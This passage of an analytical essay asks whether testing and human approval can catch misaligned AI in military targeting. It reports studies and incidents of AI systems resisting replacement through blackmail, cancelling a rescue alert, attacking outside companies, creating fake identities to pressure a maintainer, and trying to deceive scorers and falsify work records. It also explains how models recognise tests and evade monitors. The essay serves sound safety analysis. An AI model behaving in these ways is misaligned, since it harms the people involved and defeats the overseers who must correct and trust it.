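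### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A faithful weapon might recognise every trial and still shoot as it would in battle. Some evidence suggests that many models do not act on what they recognise. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison of 25 models in which only five complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1 per cent depending on whether they believed they were being observed. In another study, remarks about testing had little effect on what models did.

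Five of 25 models is still a fifth, four times the 5 per cent prior in the example, although a gap of 1 per cent may be harmless. Apollo and OpenAI also deleted passages that mentioned a test from a model's reasoning, and the model then acted covertly against its instructions more often. It did so less often when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none. Hobbhahn says the changes were statistically clear but did not account for all of the behaviour.

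A model that recognises a test does not always behave well. In OpenAI's training run, the model wrote more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started. A model may recognise a test and guess wrongly what the testers want. A weapon that recognised its trials could therefore still fail some of them. Testers could learn from those failures, but they could not rely on the passes.

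The effect of correcting a model is harder to judge. In one test, Apollo checks whether a model will falsify a log when the readings exceed a permitted limit. Between the late stage of that training run and the model's release, misaligned actions in this test fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent, and reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. OpenAI does not yet know whether the model learned to act well for the right reasons or learned to stop writing such thoughts down.

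This weakens the second half of Wood's reply, that engineers can fix what the trials find. If they retrain a drone that attacked its operator and it then passes, they may have changed its goal, or they may only have taught it not to attack operators on the range. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) notes that models can produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who helped investigate a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents, made a similar objection when Astra scored zero on a test that recreated the incident's conditions. Transformer quotes him as calling such sudden improvements a sign of "whack-a-mole", in which a company suppresses specific behaviours but leaves their cause in place. He infers this from the pattern of scores, and a real change of goal could produce the same pattern. Even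 so, a pass after retraining on the same fault is weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt.

### More realistic trials

If models behave differently because they recognise tests, researchers can try to make the tests unrecognisable. UK AISI built a tool that imitates the software environment in which a model normally works. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used it to test whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in an AI company. They found no sabotage. UK AISI reports that the models could not reliably distinguish real tasks run through the tool from the originals. But the scenarios written to tempt the models remained somewhat recognisable as tests, and two of the models could tell tests from real use when asked.

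An army could do something similar by replaying sensor recordings from real engagements. This would remove many of the clues found on a test range and make trials hard to distinguish from routine interceptions. But an army has few recordings of critical engagements and none of future wars. It would have to invent those scenarios, which are the kind that models could still partly recognise.

AI companies have much more test material than armies do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation that used more than 54,000 coding tasks from the company's own staff. An army with ten critical engagements a year would need more than 5,000 years to collect as many examples. In the simulation, Astra drew about half as many warnings for more serious misaligned behaviour as the previous model, but OpenAI notes that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across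 settings.

A trial also has to look real to the machine, which may misjudge what is real. When Apollo tried to test how an OpenAI model would react to news about its successor, it had to rebuild the scenario because the model would not believe that the successor existed. A weapon with an old map or a wrong clock could likewise mistake a real battle for an exercise. That mistake is also dangerous, since some of Anthropic's models attacked real companies' computers while writing that they were in a simulation. Researchers at Anthropic accept that simulated deployments never perfectly replicate real ones, and that choosing cases in which a model does not mention a test is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness of being tested.

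### Looking inside the model

Inspecting a model's internal activity could in principle reveal what its behaviour does not show. Heidari and colleagues tried this with six models whose inner workings are open to researchers. They gave each model pairs of short prompts, one saying it was talking to a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and recorded how its internal activity differed. They used that difference as a scale, called a probe, to score other prompts. Given a random test prompt and a random real conversation, the probe at each model's best layer rated the test prompt as more like a test over 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign of awareness that it was being tested.

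The models therefore contain information that they seldom state, though the probe may partly respond to differences in style between test questions and ordinary chat. The probe was also almost useless for predicting which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. A more basic problem is that researchers cannot easily check whether a probe is right, because nobody knows for certain when a model has recognised a test without mentioning it.

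Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention this in its written reasoning. When a prompt identified it as the type of model that does this, it marked 99.7 per cent of its answers to a standard multiple-choice exam but only 14.8 per cent of its replies in ordinary conversations. The researchers then tried to predict the mark from the model's internal activity, without using any information about what the mark meant. They used ten probes, 22 versions of a method that translates internal activity into words, and a second model trained to answer questions about that activity. None of them predicted the mark reliably. Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy case in several respects, because the model relied on conspicuous cues and its answers carried a visible symbol.

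Even if an army could always detect when a weapon recognised a test, it would not know whether the weapon was loyal, because a loyal weapon can recognise a test too. The army would have to identify the weapon's goal. Anthropic tried to establish what one of its models had really believed during the attacks on real companies. It had the full record and complete access to the model, and it already knew what the model had done, but it found only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state. An army would need a clearer answer before anything had gone wrong, and it might have to get that answer by inspecting a model owned by a contractor.

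Researchers can also improve the test by finding the pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test, suppressing it and running the test again. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely in some cases to take misaligned actions, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). A weapon that behaved worse with the pattern suppressed should fail its review. If its behaviour did not change, the army would learn less, because current tools cannot confirm that the weapon has stopped recognising the test.

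### Gradual deployment

The army could instead test a few weapons under real conditions by putting them into service where mistakes would do little harm, with an officer approving each shot, and give them more autonomy as their record grows. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, restricting its use inside the company at first and adding a monitoring system that alerts people who can stop its work.

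Unplanned events can correct a judgement based on tests. Anthropic admits that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment as severe as its models showed in the attacks on real companies. In September 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents. An AI company can learn from such an incident and continue, but an army might not get that chance if its first incident is an attack on a neutral country.

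Gradual deployment also takes a long time to reach the conditions that matter most. A first phase of 1,000 engagements would include one critical engagement on average, with a 37 per cent chance of including none. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate in critical engagements is below 0.1 per cent, the army would need 3,000 of them without a failure, which would take 300 years at ten a year. Thirty weapons in similar service could provide the same evidence in ten years, but only if their failures were independent, which is unlikely when they all run the same software.

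OpenAI's researchers warn that a model that behaves well only because it believes it is being monitored may misbehave once it believes it isn't. Years of supervised service would show only how the weapon behaves while an officer can refuse its shots. The army would have to remove that check to find out how the weapon behaves without it, but removing the check is the step it hoped the trial would justify.

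## Evidence that AI systems act against the people they work for

No army has published evidence of a misaligned weapon, so the best evidence comes from AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and government testers caught agents breaking rules, attacking other organisations and deceiving people. The implications for weapons depend on why the agents behaved this way.

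An agent overreaches when it breaks its principal's limits to complete an assigned task. It pursues an independent end when it works towards something nobody assigned, such as staying in service. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy supply trucks in one valley. The drone overreaches if it follows the trucks into the next valley, where it has no permission to fire, and pursues an independent end if it lets some trucks escape so that its mission lasts longer. Once all the trucks are gone, the overreaching drone has no further reason to break the rules, but the drone trying to extend its mission still does.

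Overreach can kill just as many people. It also counts as misalignment, because the commander wanted the trucks destroyed within certain limits and the drone tries to destroy them without those limits. But it is easier to predict, since the commander at least knows the task.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic gave the model emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model would "often attempt to blackmail the engineer" by threatening to reveal the affair.

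That June Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several companies, also called *Agentic Misalignment*. The researchers placed each model in a fictional company, where it could read sensitive information and send emails without approval, and gave it only harmless business goals. They then put pressure on the model by having the company either plan to replace it with a newer one or change direction in a way that conflicted with the model's goal, according to the highlights in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*.

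Models from every developer tested misbehaved in some cases. In one version of a blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. In other scenarios, models leaked secrets to a competitor.

In the most extreme scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen to survive. The model could cancel the automatic alert that would have brought rescuers, and most of the models did so in at least some runs. The blog post *Literature Review* calls this "lethal inaction", although cancelling the alert is an action. An AI system controlling a missile battery could do something similar by withdrawing its warning about an incoming drone.

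Anthropic attributes the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning", not confusion, in an announcement reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). The evidence is the reasoning the models wrote before they acted.

A model that blackmails someone to avoid replacement seems to be pursuing an independent end, since nobody told it to stay in service. A model that resists the company's new direction, by contrast, is still doing its assigned job, but the company no longer wants that job done. This would be dangerous in any weapon that can keep operating after its orders change. A drone that kept hunting trucks after a ceasefire, and avoided recall messages, would be following its original order against the wishes of the commander who gave it.

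The usual objection to the study is that its scenarios are contrived, and Anthropic largely accepts this. The researchers designed them so that the model could avoid replacement or achieve its goal only by doing harm. An email about an affair, placed next to one about a replacement, practically invites blackmail, and a model that has learned from a great deal of fiction may simply continue the story. One result counts against this explanation. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs that it judged to be real and in 6.5 per cent of those it judged to be tests. If it had merely been playing along with an obvious fiction, one would expect the opposite. (What a model writes about being tested is an unreliable guide to what it has recognised, so this is only modest evidence.)

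The study does not show that any model has a lasting goal. Each run covered a few emails and the next started afresh, whereas a weapon with a concealed goal would have to keep it for years. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no cases in real use of the behaviour seen in the study. When UK AISI later tested four models as research assistants in an AI company, it found no sabotage.

### The attack on Hugging Face

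In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use the flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents without the filters that normally block hacking, and tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They broke into the company's internal systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

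OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate AI agents on its premises for six days. Their findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The report draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged and about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential details.

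Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because the specified flaw gave no access to the hidden data. OpenAI says in its technical report that the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the hidden data without using the flaw. But they expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. The AI classified 97 of them as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, though METR did not have time to check the classifications closely. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI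 had never switched on the check for cheating, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the answer it already had.

The agents pursued a high score at the expense of what OpenAI wanted it to measure. Their task was to show whether a model could exploit a particular flaw, and an agent that fakes a pass makes the test useless. OpenAI calls the attack reward hacking, meaning that a model finds an unintended way to earn a high score. In a separate summary, it describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The attack still looks like overreach, and Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's own account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", Fortune (2026) reported. An army that scored its drones by confirmed kills might similarly end up with drones that produced false confirmations.

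OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post on a website showing a particular time, but the website had no setting for the time. The agent took full control of the computer to change the time, and the training process rewarded it for succeeding. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the attack. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. Companies want persistent agents, and armies would want persistent weapons, but persistence also gives a system more time to turn to forbidden methods.

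Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help others, which overreach does not explain. Other agents asked one that could have kept working for a long time to end its run so that they could learn about the scorer. It hesitated, then wrote, "Sacrifice rational." Nobody at OpenAI had given it the goal of helping other agents cheat, so this is the closest any agent in the incident came to pursuing a goal of its own. The classification found a wish to help peers or the group in 21 of the 100 agents.

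There are less worrying explanations for this. Several of the agents that made such sacrifices, including this one, thought they had already spoiled their chances. OpenAI also trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes this habit carried over to the message board. Still, hundreds of agents took directions from one another in an attack their principal had not authorised.

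Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent refused to take part, and another held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to some data, but asked the other agents for permission and dropped the plan when one objected. At most six agents considered alerting a person, and none did.

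At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in falsifying the records of their work. About 7 per cent of the records contained a successful falsification, though the ones METR found were only small tests. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. This is encouraging for human oversight, because a person watching these agents would usually have seen what they were doing. However, METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR could not rule out that the model had missed something or lied.

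### Agents that deceived a reviewer

Later in July, UK AISI caught agents trying to deceive people directly. It had set them a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with access to the real internet and without the companies' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

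In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. The agent looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and the attack failed.

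This is the closest real parallel to the imaginary drone that shows its officer a misleading picture of an ambulance. The maintainer had a veto, and the agent lied to try to get around it. The case differs from the drone's in that the maintainer was an outsider, not the agent's principal, and the agent was still trying to solve the challenge AISI had set. AISI had never told it to deceive anyone. The case therefore counts as overreach, and it shows that a system can have a reason to deceive the person who can stop it even if it has no goal of its own.

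AISI was partly responsible for the conditions, because some of the prompts contained errors that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge by permitted means, and none specifically told it to leave real people alone. But the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI does not yet know how far the agent understood that the people were real. Most of the 19 actions came from one long series of attempts by a single agent, so the share of runs affected is at best a rough estimate of how often this behaviour occurs.

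### How much the test conditions explain

OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as an outlier that required an unlikely combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. That combination could easily occur in war, even if it is unusual in an office. Commanders sometimes give orders that nobody can carry out, a mission may last for days, and drones that fight together need to communicate.

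A better reason for caution about the results is that the main model, a research prototype OpenAI never meant to release, ran without the instructions and monitoring that come with the company's products. When OpenAI tried its production setup on the same kind of task, attacks on outside infrastructure became rarer, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

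These experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI designed them after the attack to cover the behaviour it had just seen, so they may be weaker evidence about the next kind of overreach. A hundredfold reduction might also leave an army with a serious problem. If a planning system without safeguards would overreach in 5 per cent of its missions, with them it would still do so in 0.05 per cent, or five missions in 10,000.

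An army could not copy every safeguard that companies use. A filter that blocks requests about hacking works because most customers do not need to hack. A similar filter on a system that selects targets would stop it from helping to kill people, which would make the system useless. The army would have to rely on instructions, monitoring and limits on what the system can access.

Anthropic still rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The company knows its models well, but it also has an interest in selling them. The rating covers only catastrophes, so it could be accurate even if the model contributed to a wrongful strike. It is also hard to convert into the probability that an army needs. In the earlier example, the benefits of the better human check equalled its drawbacks when the chance of misalignment was 1.7 per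 cent, and "low" could mean a chance above or below that.

The rates from the incidents are not representative, because testers deliberately chose hard tasks and removed safeguards. The incidents are still strong evidence that capable agents overreach, since models from both OpenAI and Anthropic did so on the real internet. The evidence that agents pursue independent ends is weaker. It consists mainly of the blackmail experiments and the help that some agents gave each other, and neither shows a goal that lasts from one task to the next.

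Defenders of the performance argument have a partial reply. Overreach appeared in tests, and the agents seldom tried to hide it from people, so an army could measure it and include it in the machine's error rate. The army would need to run trials with impossible orders, long missions and many copies in contact with one another, because a record of ordinary interceptions would not show how a weapon behaves when it cannot succeed within the rules.

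### Which military systems could be misaligned

The agents in these incidents were general-purpose language models that could write programs, search the internet and reason about how people would judge their work. Most military software does none of these things. A common objection is that weapons are too narrow to have goals, but weapons vary greatly in how narrow they are.

| System | What the software decides | Possible misalignment | How far the evidence from AI agents applies |
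|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile | How to steer towards a target that a person has chosen | Almost none | Not at all |
| Onboard target recogniser | What label to give an object in a picture | A wrong cue or a badly chosen score, but no plan | Very little |
| Drone swarm | Which drone searches, follows or attacks | A joint goal that differs from the commander's | Partly, depending on how the drones make decisions |
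| Language model that ranks targets or drafts plans | Which targets, reasons and options an officer sees | Overreach, and possibly an independent end | Mostly |

The objection is correct about the homing missile. Its designers wrote the rule it follows, and it has no information about officers, trials or the wider war. A flare or a faulty sensor may make it hit the wrong thing, but it cannot time its errors to serve a purpose. If armies used only machines like this, it would be right to treat the human check as a guard against inaccuracy, as the performance argument does.

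An onboard recogniser is a little more complicated because engineers train it on pictures, and it may have learned to recognise the road where trucks usually drive instead of the trucks themselves. It takes in an image and returns a label and a score, and many recognisers keep no memory of earlier images. A recogniser without memory has no record that an officer refused its last proposal, so it cannot plan around the next refusal. Its errors may be systematic and deadly, and a person can still catch them, but they are not strategic unless someone has planted a hidden trigger in the software.

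Some drone swarms follow a few fixed rules, such as keeping a certain distance from the nearest drone and dividing up the search area. Designers could instead train a swarm in a simulator and reward the drones for what they achieve together. That objective could be badly specified even if no drone understands language. For example, a swarm rewarded for keeping an area clear might learn to drive civilians out of it.

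The Hugging Face attack shows a further danger for swarms of drones that can reason and message each other. In the attack, some agents assigned tasks that many others carried out without asking whether OpenAI had approved. One coordinating agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. If one drone in a swarm exceeded its authority and the rest treated its messages as orders, the commander could lose control of all of them. An inspector examining each drone separately might find nothing wrong, because the fault would appear only when a drone received an improper instruction from another.

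Some of the agents set up ways to restrain one another, including holds and vetoes, and a few of these worked. But the authority behind them came from the agents as a group. A commander needs to know that each drone will put a person's orders above another drone's.

### Language models that choose what the officer sees

A weapon does not have to be misaligned itself to carry out a misaligned plan, which is the strongest reply to the objection about narrow weapons. A homing missile flies towards whatever target it is given. If a language model chose that target for a bad reason, the missile's accuracy makes it more likely that the wrong people will die.

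Armed forces already use language models at this stage. In 2026 the press reported that the US military was using Claude within Maven, a Pentagon system that combines intelligence and helps officers find and choose targets. This is compatible with Anthropic's refusal to supply models for fully autonomous weapons, because people still approve the strikes. On the usual definitions, a missile that an officer launches at a target found this way is not an autonomous weapon. Rules that apply only to autonomous weapons could therefore miss the stage where the evidence of misalignment is most relevant.

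The model can affect the result without controlling the missile. Suppose drones and satellites find 400 possible targets overnight and the officers on duty have time to examine 40. The model picks the 40 and writes a paragraph about each. The officers study these carefully and reject four, but the model alone has ruled out the other 360. If one of those is a launcher that will fire on the city in the morning, the officers' veto doesn't help, because they can only reject targets the model has proposed.

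Overreach would be enough to distort the list. A model rewarded in training for proposals that officers approved might favour targets that are easy to approve over those that matter most, or leave a doubtful report about civilians out of the summary. The summary could then mislead officers even if every sentence in it were true. The model would be getting approval without doing the work that approval is meant to certify, as the agents in OpenAI's test tried to do with the scorer.

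A model with a goal of its own could do more harm in the same position. It could steer a campaign by ranking some kinds of target slightly higher every day, and no single proposal would look suspicious. Nothing in the incidents of 2026 resembles this. The agents worked on one task at a time, and most left plenty of evidence of what they were doing. An army should consider this much less likely than overreach, though it would also be much harder to discover.

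Armies can reduce both risks by limiting the model's task, tools and memory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran for hours or days, used tools and could store messages for one another. A model that ranks one list of targets, has no other tools and keeps no memory of the list afterwards has far fewer opportunities to get round its limits. It could still omit or misdescribe a target, but it could not try one method after another until something worked. A language model used this way is more like the onboard recogniser, so the objection about narrow systems partly applies to it.

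It may be hard to limit a model to ranking targets. An officer who uses one for that will soon want it to request new images, check which aircraft are available and revise the plan when the weather changes, and each addition makes it more like an agent. AI companies have already expanded the role of AI in their own research in this way. Pistillo and colleagues report that staff first handed routine work to agents, then most of the checking, and are now starting to hand over some decisions about what to work on. They estimate that staff review less than 0.01 per cent of what the agents do, usually after other AI systems have selected the cases.

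Pistillo and colleagues also expect misalignment to be harder to detect in high-level decisions than in narrow tasks, and their reason applies to military planning too. An officer can see that the label "truck" is wrong when the picture shows an ambulance, but no picture can show whether a bridge should come before a radar station on tonight's list. To challenge that ranking, the officer would need to know which targets the model left out and why, and would need to learn this from a source other than the model.

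## What a person needs in order to stop a misaligned system

An officer who gets both the target list and the reasons for it from one model has a veto but little basis for using it. To stop a misaligned system, a person needs five things:

1. information that does not come only from the machine
2. the competence to judge that information
3. enough time to judge it
4. a veto that the machine cannot undo
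5. resistance to persuasion by the machine

Existing standards cover some of these needs. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who studied air-defence systems, want operators to understand the weapon and the situation around it, and to be able to scrutinise the machine's output. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, cites their work and adds time, training and a command culture that expects scrutiny. Neither list covers a machine that circumvents an operator's refusal or persuades the operator to reverse it. A weapon faithful to its commander would do neither, so both lists seem to assume that the weapon is faithful.

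### One strike approval

The drone with a concealed goal has again sent the officer a misleading picture of an ambulance, and will fire unless the officer refuses within ten seconds. This time the officer can also question a language model that explains the drone's proposals.

If the officer has only the drone's image to go on, the strike goes ahead. More care would not change this, because an officer who studied the image for longer would still see a truck.

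The army could supply a second picture, from an aircraft the drone does not control. It shows the back of the vehicle, with a stretcher rack behind the open door. An officer who has never seen this enemy's green ambulances may think the rack is for cargo. The two pictures then seem consistent, so the officer approves the strike with more confidence than before.

An officer who would recognise the rack must also see the picture in time to stop the drone from firing. If the picture takes forty seconds to arrive and the drone fires after ten, the officer sees it too late.

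Even if an operator correctly refuses a strike within the time limit, the refusal may not last. It applies to only one request, and the drone's software determines what counts as a new one. The drone can wait a few minutes, list the vehicle again under a new number and send the request to another operator who has no second picture.

Controls can also fail without any bad intent. US Patriot crews adopted a standby rule after the loss of the British Tornado, but it did not prevent the loss of the US Navy fighter. A tactical director ordered crews to ready the launchers, meaning only to prepare, and the system engaged automatically. ARI, citing John Hawley's study of the Patriot, reports that the director either did not know or did not remember that the order would have this effect.

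The officer might also refuse at first, then give way when the language model replies falsely that the vehicle has carried mortar rounds all week and that a friendly platoon is within mortar range. The officer has only seconds to weigh these claims.

The check works only if all five conditions hold. If each held in 80 per cent of strikes, independently of the others, all five would hold in 33 per cent. That is close to the share of deaths that the better check prevented in the break-even example. A misaligned machine could lower that figure by waiting to act until one of the conditions fails.

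### Looking for mistakes and missing deception

Operators who check a machine's work learn the signs of its mistakes, such as a blurred picture, a middling score or a "tank" reported in a hospital car park. They then concentrate on proposals that show these signs, which is sensible because nobody can study every proposal and accidental errors often show them. But a deceptive machine can falsify selected proposals and make them look like all the others.

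If 70 of every 100 honest mistakes look odd, and an officer who studies every odd proposal recognises 80 per cent of the mistakes among them, the check stops 56 of the 100. A deceptive proposal looks odd only about as often as a sound one, perhaps 5 times in 100, so the same officer stops 4 of every 100 deceptive proposals. An army that had tested its check on honest mistakes would expect it to stop 56 per cent of all wrongful strikes, 14 times the share of deceptive ones it would actually stop. If the officer instead studied one proposal in ten at random, the check would stop 8 of every 100 deceptive proposals, which is better but still poor.

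Training officers on past mistakes makes them better at spotting known signs of error, but a machine that learns which of its proposals they refuse can avoid showing those signs.

Real officers are also likely to miss many honest mistakes because of automation bias. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes how people trust an automated system's output too much and overlook signs of trouble that it has not flagged. Keating cites reports by the Israeli magazine *+972* that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that proposed targets early in the war in Gaza, even though it was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time.

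Time pressure makes people less likely to question a machine, according to research by Mary Cummings that ARI cites. In January 2026 researchers at Wharton, a US business school, found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results. Defense One (2026) reports that users relied on a model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". None of those users was approving a strike, and an officer who must answer for the deaths may well be more careful.

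Greater accuracy probably makes the bias worse. An officer who finds mistakes in one proposal in ten has a reason to keep looking, but one who finds them in one in a thousand may stop. A better record, which the performance argument treats as grounds for removing the officer's check, would therefore also make that check less effective while it remained in place, and a misaligned machine could have such a record.

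### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command reported that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and the analyst had produced it with AI, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in September in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

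Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, which commanders are used to treating as reliable, and circulated it. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only shortly before the operation, discovered the mistake and called the operation off.

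The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the cargo really was. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Three senators have asked for investigations, but the material they released does not independently confirm the story, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*.

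If the account is right, people were involved at every stage of this process, and most of them passed the error on. The standard format hid how the analyst had reached the conclusion. A reader might also have thought that several sources agreed, because the chatbot had merged them into one answer. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

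The check eventually worked because there was still time before the boarding. But CNN's account does not explain exactly how the officials found the error, as Keating points out, so it is hard to credit any particular procedure. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that a source familiar with military policy told CNN there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties.

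The chatbot apparently wasn't trying to deceive anyone, so it had done nothing to make its false claim hold up when officials examined it. A deceptive system could have anticipated their check and chosen a ship whose real cargo was easy to mistake for nuclear equipment. If officials had checked the claim by asking the same chatbot, they would only have gotten the same answer.

On the first day of the war, a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. *Measure what the machine does not what it means* reports that a preliminary US military investigation found the strike had relied on outdated intelligence, and that publicly available satellite images would have shown a sports field beside the building. Independent information was therefore available, but it did not prevent the strike. The role of Maven, Palantir's targeting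 system, is still unclear. Palantir has since upgraded Maven to review its intelligence again before it recommends a target. That may catch old data, but it would not help against a misaligned system, because the system would be reviewing its own work.

Someone also has to work out how officers should check such systems, and the Pentagon has few people doing this. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, cites an audit for the US Congress which found that the office assigned to oversee the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

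### Whether the officer must know what the machine intends

The neuroscientist Uri Maoz doubts that people can oversee military AI without knowing what it intends. In *Having 'Humans in the Loop' in an AI War is an Illusion*, an April 2026 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, he argues that people lack this knowledge because they do not really understand how AI works inside. He calls this problem an "intention gap" and considers the debate about humans in the loop a comforting distraction from it.

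An approval may cover less than it seems to. An officer who approves a strike on a bridge agrees that the bridge is a lawful and useful target. If the model chose the bridge because striking it would keep aircraft away from a radar station and leave the station standing, the officer has approved one step of a plan without knowing the plan. Better pictures of the bridge would not reveal the plan, and engineers cannot yet reliably read a model's goals from its internal activity.

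But a person can veto many strikes without knowing what the machine intends, because the harm is visible in the target itself. An officer who sees a red cross through a separate camera can refuse the strike whether the drone has a bad sensor, a badly specified objective or a concealed goal. Oversight is illusory in Maoz's sense when the harm lies instead in why the machine chose a target or what it left out.

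*Measure what the machine does not what it means*, a reply to Maoz, describes the strike on the school as close to the scenario he warned about. On the investigators' preliminary account, though, old data was enough to cause the strike, and knowing more about a machine's intentions would not have updated the data. The reply's title recommends measuring behaviour instead. That is reasonable for honest errors, but a machine that recognises when people are measuring it can behave differently at other times.

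Global Security Review's *Why the first AI war is still a human struggle* takes the opposite view from Maoz. Analysts verify intelligence, lawyers review it, and commanders make the final decision on targets, which US Army doctrine gives them the authority to make. This shows that people still have the power to refuse, but not that they know enough to use it, because the doctrine doesn't determine what the person approving a target can see. If the analyst, the lawyer and the commander all work from one report, a falsehood in it can mislead all three.

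### When the machine argues back

An officer who asks an AI system to justify its proposal gives it a chance to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive AI systems and people are. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

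The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the researchers paid for about eight hours of preparation each. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI over two four-hour sessions and studied what it would have written in their place, but they still moved opinions 4.1 points less than the AI did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

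An officer who intends to refuse a strike most resembles the participants who initially opposed the policy. Of those who talked to AI, 48 per cent ended up supporting the policy, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. Knowing more about an issue gave only modest protection. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

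The experiments concerned political opinions, which can't be checked the way an officer can often check whether a vehicle is an ambulance. Officers are trained to expect deception, at least from the enemy. The researchers also told the AI systems what to argue for, so the experiments measured the systems' ability to persuade, not their tendency to mislead. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that misaligned systems could sway the people who audit them, but they did not test it.

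In the first study, the AI systems answered almost at once with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests that an army could reduce a targeting system's influence by limiting it to a few fixed fields, such as the type of vehicle, its position and the evidence for both, and by forbidding open conversation at the moment of approval.

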